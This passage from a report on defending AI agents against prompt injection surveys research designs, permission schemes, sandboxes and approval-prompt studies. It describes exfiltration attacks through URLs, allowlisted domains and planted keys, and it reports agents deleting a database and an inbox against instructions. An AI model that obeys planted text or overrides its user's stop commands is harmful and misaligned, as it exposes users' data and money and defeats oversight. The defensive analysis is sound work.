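| Attack success, MCPTox | 38.1% | 12.3% | 6.1% |
| Attack success, AgentLAB | 76.3% | 35.2% | 29.4% |
| Average time, 200 AgentDojo cases | 6.3 s | 81.7 s | 10.3 s |

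CaMeL is safe on AgentDojo, but it is slow and completes about a third fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. Li and colleagues ran CaMeL themselves, and its developers might have got better results. CaMeL's failures on MCPTox do not contradict its proofs, which assume that tool descriptions can be trusted.

In another of their tests, on Agent Security Bench with Llama 3.3 70B, removing the argument rules raised attack success from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the model that adds permissions barely changed attack success, but it lowered task success under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%.

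The reviewing model is also a weak point. Li and colleagues attribute some of the successful attacks on AgentLAB to it. An attacker who spreads instructions over several records can make a harmful step look necessary, and the model then approves too broad a permission. These attacks were prepared in advance, and an attacker who adapted to the model would probably succeed more often. The attacker's wording does not affect the part of ToolFence that runs as ordinary code.

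ToolFence would probably not protect the bookkeeper's payment to the courier either. In Li and colleagues' example, the user names a bill, and an attacker's message from another source gives a false payee. The rule requires the payee to come from the bill, so the agent ignores the message. But the bookkeeper told her agent to take the details from the suppliers' emails, and one of them contains the false account number, so the number comes from the permitted source and passes the check. In a separate test on banking tasks, the only unauthorised proposals that got past all of ToolFence's checks came from one task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. Li and colleagues accept that checking where a value came from cannot solve this problem.

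### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Zhao and colleagues object that CaMeL does not suit open-ended agents, which choose each tool call as they go. For example, a coding agent with a failing test must read the error message before it can choose which file to change. Their system, ClawGuard, uses a model to derive rules from the user's request and asks the user to confirm them before the first tool call. Ordinary software then checks every command, file and network address against the rules, and refers unclear cases to the user. ClawGuard blocked every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark with all five models they tested, though the unprotected models blocked at least 92.78% of attacks on this kind of benchmark. When the attack text was planted in skill files, ClawGuard blocked 86.67% of attacks on average, compared with 56.67% without it.

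The objection is strong, but it applies to fewer tasks than one might think. The bookkeeper's agent cannot know in advance how many invoices are due, but a program with a loop and a condition can handle any number of them. CaMeL fails when the planning model cannot list the possibilities beforehand, for example when the user asks the agent to do whatever a colleague requests in an email.

Costa and colleagues offer a compromise for some of these tasks. Suppose the user wants a calendar entry if any email asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no, and pass only that answer to the planning model. A policy may then let the agent act on the answer, since the email has influenced the plan by only one bit. The answer could also come from a short list, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email. An attacker might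 still control which action is picked, so the list should contain only actions the user would accept even if a stranger chose them.

Prudentia, an agent by Kolluri and colleagues, builds on FIDES and can ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which the software then treats as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten tool calls. This is convenient, but it would work badly for the printing company's email, because the bookkeeper would see an ordinary invoice and endorse all of it, including the hidden line in white type.

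Kolluri and colleagues also argue that the usual comparisons exaggerate the drawbacks of these designs. Benchmarks count every task an unprotected agent completes, but in practice such an agent would have to ask the user before each consequential call. When they counted these approvals, the ranking changed. The table shows AgentDojo results with OpenAI's o3-mini.

| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Approvals needed, all completed tasks |
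|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before each consequential call | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

By this measure, labels let an agent do more on its own, because it needs the user's approval only for calls that the policies do not clear. The comparison is fair if the alternative is an agent that asks for approval of every call. But Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user would recognise and refuse every harmful call, so they have not tested how safe the approvals are.

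Prudentia also did well on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites. It blocked every attack without asking for approval, while attacks diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site. But the user's tasks in WASP were only to post a comment or upvote a post, which the agent could do without reading anything other people had written, and most jobs people want to give a web agent are more complicated.

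### Use in products

Released agents seem to rely mainly on human approval instead. Kolluri and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's computer-use agent and GitHub Copilot depend on human confirmation before consequential actions. They presented labels as a way to reduce these requests, not as an existing feature of the products. Microsoft has published code and a tutorial for FIDES, and code for ToolFence and ClawGuard is also public. Other developers can therefore adopt these designs, but the releases are not evidence that any product has done so, and products may have changed since February.

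GitHub Copilot's chat in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, follows a simpler rule. It can call read-only tools on its own, but the user has to approve calls to any others. Whether a call needs approval depends on the tool, not on where the arguments came from. An invoice agent that worked this way would ask the bookkeeper to approve all three payments in the same way, and she would have to notice the courier's new account number herself.

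## Setting an agent's permissions

An approval prompt relies on the bookkeeper to catch whatever the model missed. Her firm can also limit in advance what the agent could do if a malicious email took control of it. Neither training nor filtering guarantees that a model will ignore planted text, so a developer should assume that anything the agent reads may steer it and grant only access whose misuse the firm could tolerate. This is a strict form of least privilege, the security rule that a component gets only the access its task requires.

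Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* splits the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better models have made failures less likely, but the possible damage has grown because companies give better models more access. A year earlier, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but it now routinely grants that access. Restricting permissions limits the damage whatever the cause, so it would also have helped with Replit's agent, which deleted a live database with no attacker involved.

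### Dangerous combinations

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave users a short test for the risk of data theft. An agent is exposed if it combines:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally that an attacker could use to steal data

Removing any one of these stops the theft, because the attacker then has nothing to steal, no way to instruct the agent, or no way to get the data out. A single tool can supply all three, as the GitHub server did. Willison wrote mainly for people who combine tools from different suppliers, since no supplier can check the whole combination. When researchers demonstrated such thefts in finished products, vendors usually responded by blocking the route for sending data out, which he considers the easiest of the three to remove.

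The trifecta covers only data theft. Stealing money with the courier's false account number doesn't require access to private data, so hiding every private file from the agent would not prevent it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader. It lists three properties: [A] the agent processes untrustworthy inputs, [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and [C] it can change something or communicate externally. Meta says an agent should have no more than two of these in one session until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. If an agent needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise it.

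| Pair | Example | How the developer restricts the third property |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A travel assistant that searches the web and holds the user's private details | The user confirms every booking or payment, and the agent cannot visit addresses it has made up itself |
| A and C | A research assistant that browses the web and fills in forms | The browser runs without the user's logins, and the agent gets little private information |
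| B and C | A coding agent with access to a company's live systems | Software filters what the agent reads according to who wrote it |

The invoice agent has all three properties. Limiting it to messages from trusted senders may not remove A, because the attacker may be writing from the courier's own mailbox. Restricting C is more practical, for example by letting the agent prepare payments that a person or another system then checks.

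Meta says that its rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or false information in its answers, and that it can fail if users confirm actions without checking them. The rule also treats each property as either present or absent, so a payment tool with a £50 limit counts the same as one that can empty the account. An agent with only A and C can still do harm. If it reads strangers' comments and can also post on the firm's public page, an attacker can publish in the firm's name. If the page counted as a sensitive system, so would almost every useful tool.

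Untrusted text can also reach an agent that nobody has classified as reading it. In February 2026, as a test, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt and asked them to run it. The colleague pasted it into Claude Code. The prompt's routine setup steps included an instruction to read a file of cloud passwords and send it to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the passwords 24 times. The instruction came from the user, so the model had little reason to refuse it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have helped.

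### Sources, sinks and scope

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses source–sink analysis, a method engineers already applied to ordinary software. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party, following a link or using a tool. An attack needs both, so a developer can list the sources and sinks and consider every path from a source to a sink.

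For the invoice agent, the sources are the mail and file tools and the descriptions of all four tools. The sinks are sending mail and sending payments. The bookkeeper's request doesn't require a path from her incoming email to outgoing mail, so the developer can remove that path. The job does require a path from email to payments, so the developer can only narrow that one. The trifecta doesn't cover the payment path because it involves no private data, and the Rule of Two groups it with the path to outgoing mail.

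OpenAI works on sinks because filtering the sources does not catch the best attacks. In 2025, outside researchers reported an email that looked like a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. It claimed the reader's assistant had full authorization to look up an employee's details and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked for thorough research on the day's emails. OpenAI says recognising such an email is as hard as recognising a lie, and that the filter often lacks the context it needs.

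OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can grant refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so its software caps the refunds and flags suspicious messages. In ChatGPT, a mechanism called Safe Url is designed to detect when the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way to do the task. The article does not report how often this mechanism misses a transfer.

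OpenAI's Model Spec requires the model to work within a "scope of autonomy", which records what the agent may do on a job, including which tools it may use and limits on cost and time. For the invoices, the scope might allow two tools, £3,000 in total and one hour. The trifecta and the Rule of Two don't include limits on cost or time.

A scope that exists only as text in the context window works only if the model follows it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and continued after she told it to stop. The developer should therefore copy the list of permitted tools, the spending limit and the deadline into the harness, which can refuse a call regardless of what the model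 concludes.

### Limits that software can enforce

**Credentials** are the passwords, keys and tokens an agent uses to prove to another service that it may act. An attacker who controls the agent can do anything its credentials allow, as in the GitHub demonstration. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how the web version of Claude Code limits this access. The agent gets a limited credential that works only with a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and GitHub. The proxy checks each request, for instance whether the code is going to the agreed branch of the project, and only then adds the real GitHub token. Because the agent never has that token, a planted instruction cannot make the agent reveal it.

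Credentials can also be short-lived. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, gets a token with reduced permissions for each session, and Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's own. For programmers, Willison recommends credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits. A payment token that expired at the end of the run would be useless to a thief afterwards, but it wouldn't protect the bookkeeper during the run.

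The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a project on how agents should identify themselves and get authorisation. Six government agencies, led by Australia's cyber security centre and including its US and UK counterparts, have issued guidance on adopting agentic AI, and ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. Anthropic refers readers to all three for the parts of agent security that containment does not cover. It has not decided whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's permissions, and thinks the answer may be a mixture. A separate identity would suit the bookkeeper better, because the bank could limit the agent's payments without limiting hers, and its records would show which of them had made each payment.

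**Separate tools for reading and writing** let a developer grant one without the other. Anthropic says that a company can use an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can change live data. Cowork lets users open a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion.

Even reading a web page can leak data, because the address an agent requests can contain stolen information, as in EchoLeak. To limit this risk, Claude's web-fetching tool opened only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched. Willison describes how the researcher Ayush Paul exploited those links. Paul's site contained instructions for Claude to find its user's profile by following one link per letter, so the sequence of requests spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped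 the tool from following links on fetched pages.

A limit on one tool also fails if the agent can use another tool to get around it. Google's programming tool Antigravity blocked its model from opening certain files containing passwords. In a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor, the model read one anyway by running an ordinary command that prints a file's contents.

**Sandboxes** confine a program to certain files and network addresses. According to Anthropic, an agent's sandbox has to restrict both. A hijacked agent with open network access could send out the user's login keys, and one with open file access could alter the system to escape the sandbox and then reach the network. The operating system enforces these limits in Claude Code's sandbox, so they also apply to any program the agent starts.

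Files inside a sandbox remain exposed, and the software around it can have flaws. By January 2026, outsiders had reported several such flaws in Claude Code, three of which let code run before the user agreed to trust a folder. In the simplest case, a programmer downloaded a project to review it, and a settings file in the project ran the attacker's command as Claude Code started. Anthropic found that the established isolation software worked in every incident and that the parts it had written itself failed. Users may also not have a sandbox switched on, since the sandboxes in Claude Code and the open-source assistant OpenClaw are optional, according to Sophos.

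**Lists of permitted destinations** restrict where an agent can send data. They are simple to enforce but hard to get right.

| Product | What the list allowed | How researchers got data out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work | A planted file supplied the attacker's own access key, and the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account |
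| Google Antigravity | webhook.site, where anyone can record incoming requests | The agent opened an address there that contained the user's passwords |
| Salesforce Agentforce | A Salesforce domain whose registration had expired | The researchers registered the domain and received customer data through an image request |

In each case, the software enforced its list correctly. Anthropic now treats an entry on such a list as permission to use every function at that address, not just to reach it. To fix Cowork, it added a proxy that accepts only requests with the session's own token, so the attacker's key no longer works.

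OpenAI took a stricter approach with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits ChatGPT's outgoing requests. Planted text can still reach the model and distort its answers, but an attacker has fewer ways to get data out. OpenAI's Dane Stuckey recommended the mode for people at elevated risk rather than for everyone, because it makes ChatGPT less useful. Willison welcomed it, but took its existence as a sign that the default settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

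### Withdrawing access after reading

Some access is safe only until the agent reads a stranger's text, and Biba's low-water mark policy would remove it at that point. Meta allows an agent to change its pair of properties partway through a session if the change goes only one way. For example, the agent may begin by browsing the internet without private data, then gain access to internal systems once the software has switched off its outside communication.

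A developer could remove the invoice agent's mail-sending tool as soon as the agent opens an email, without affecting the job. The agent would still need its payment tool, because it has to read the invoices before it pays them. To protect payments, the developer could split the work into two sessions, one that reads the emails and fills in a form, and one that pays from the form without receiving the emails. As with CaMeL, software would still have to check the account numbers on the form.

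A new session also doesn't guarantee the fresh context window that Meta's rule relies on, because the agent's saved notes can bring back planted text. If the agent will read notes from an earlier session, any access withdrawn in that session should therefore stay withdrawn.

### How well people judge approval prompts

Most products ask the user to approve whatever access is left. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June 2026. Four relied at least partly on frequent permission prompts. The alternative was usually an automatic reviewer, and users had little information about its rules and little control over it. In ChatGPT's agent mode, users could not set any permissions for the remote browser. Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 published proposals and found none that combined formally defined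 rules, predictable enforcement and little work for the user.

Users nearly always say yes. In Anthropic's earlier figures, Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. Such a rate does not prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work, so they do push back when the question seems to merit it. (A plan also gives them more to disagree about, including matters of taste.)

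Better evidence comes from a test for which Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers. The testers thought they were taking part in an ordinary coding study, but partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if people stop reading them. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so a programmer at work might do better, but probably not well enough to make the prompt a reliable barrier.

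Some approval prompts give even an attentive user little information to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. It might show `python3 setup.py`, for example, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file.

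People also misjudge finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised an agent on programming tasks, and some of its output contained defects that caused no visible failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. Some made only generic checks, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it.

Yan tested people outside the software industry, who are more like the bookkeeper. Each of 113 participants supervised a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action, and a second decided only on those a model referred to them. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

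| Arrangement | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| Model refers some actions to the user | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| User's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 |

People who wrote their own rules did worst, mainly because most of their rules postponed the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when prompted, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Fewer prompts did not make people more careful in this study, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

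Participants did distinguish between actions. Of those who reviewed every action themselves, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling. They caught far more than Anthropic's testers did, possibly because Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. But the agent in this study overreached on its own, with no attacker trying to make its requests look normal.

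None of these studies tested a planted fact such as the courier's new account number, which a user could easily miss in a prompt. A more useful prompt would show that the number differs from the one the firm paid last month. The harness could make this comparison without the model, and could allow payments to familiar accounts without a prompt.

### Replacing the prompts

Anthropic has replaced many of Claude Code's permission prompts with a sandbox and an auto mode. In the sandbox, the agent works freely within set limits and asks for permission only before going beyond them. Anthropic says this reduced prompts by 84% in its internal use. In auto mode, a model reviews the agent's actions. This mode became the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend this to most of its Claude apps.

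Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the procedure:

1. A detector scans each tool output. If it suspects an injection, it adds a warning for the agent.
2. Reading, searching and editing files within the project go ahead without review, as does anything the user's own narrow rules allow.
3. For other actions, a classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the tool outputs or the agent's explanations.
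4. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no. If it wants to block the action, it reconsiders with more careful reasoning.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software asks the user.

The classifier never reads the tool outputs, so an attacker cannot give it instructions directly and has to make the agent propose a call that looks like something the user asked for.

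In Anthropic's first tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few real cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. *Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested auto mode on tasks with an unclear scope and found a significantly higher miss rate, particularly because edits to project files are not reviewed.

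Auto mode did better in Anthropic's later results. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers. Among real sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker evidence because people chose their own mode and may have been doing different work.

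The company also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each. These are the attack success rates.

| Agent | No review of actions | Automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's latest models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero is weak evidence about auto mode, because the models resisted nearly every attack without it. Codex, whose model was weaker, is a better test of what automatic review can add. There, review stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to the agents in the test, so an attacker who could experiment on those agents would probably do better.

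Willison accepts that auto mode is safer than constantly asking people for approval, but notes that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also describes an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. A software package's instructions tell the agent to download model files with a malicious tool before running the tests. The call to that tool fits the user's request and looks harmless.

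Anthropic acknowledges that without the tool outputs, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found a value in a record or made it up. The classifier therefore also cannot distinguish the courier's payment from the other two. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Permissions for the invoice agent

The firm can handle this month's emails without relying on the model or on constant prompts. To do so, as in the CaMeL example, it needs a list of its suppliers' accounts that the agent cannot edit, and software outside the model that checks every tool call.

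The agent can then pay the cleaning company at once. If it obeys the hidden line in the printing company's email, it cannot open the supply contract and has no tool for sending mail, but it can still pay the genuine invoice. The software blocks the courier's payment because the account number is not on the list. The bookkeeper rings the courier on the number she already has and learns that its account has not changed.

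The list does not limit amounts, so each supplier also needs a monthly limit. The bookkeeper has to protect the list, because anyone who persuades her to change it can get around the check.

| Tool | Access granted | Condition | Attack it stops | Work for the bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | This month's messages from known suppliers, read-only | The credential expires when the run ends, and the software loads no images or links | Planted text from unknown senders, and theft through web addresses, but not text from a forged or hijacked supplier's address | Keeping the list of suppliers' addresses up to date |
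| Read files | One folder of past invoices, read-only | The software blocks every other folder for all tools | Theft of the supply contract | Moving the invoices into one folder, once |
| Send mail | None | The harness doesn't offer the tool for this job | Forwarding files or messages to an outsider | Writing any replies to suppliers herself |
| Send payments | Only to accounts on the firm's list | One payment per invoice, within a monthly limit for each supplier, using a credential that expires when the run ends | The courier's false account number, repeated payments and large overpayments | Setting the limits, and one phone call whenever a supplier's account changes |
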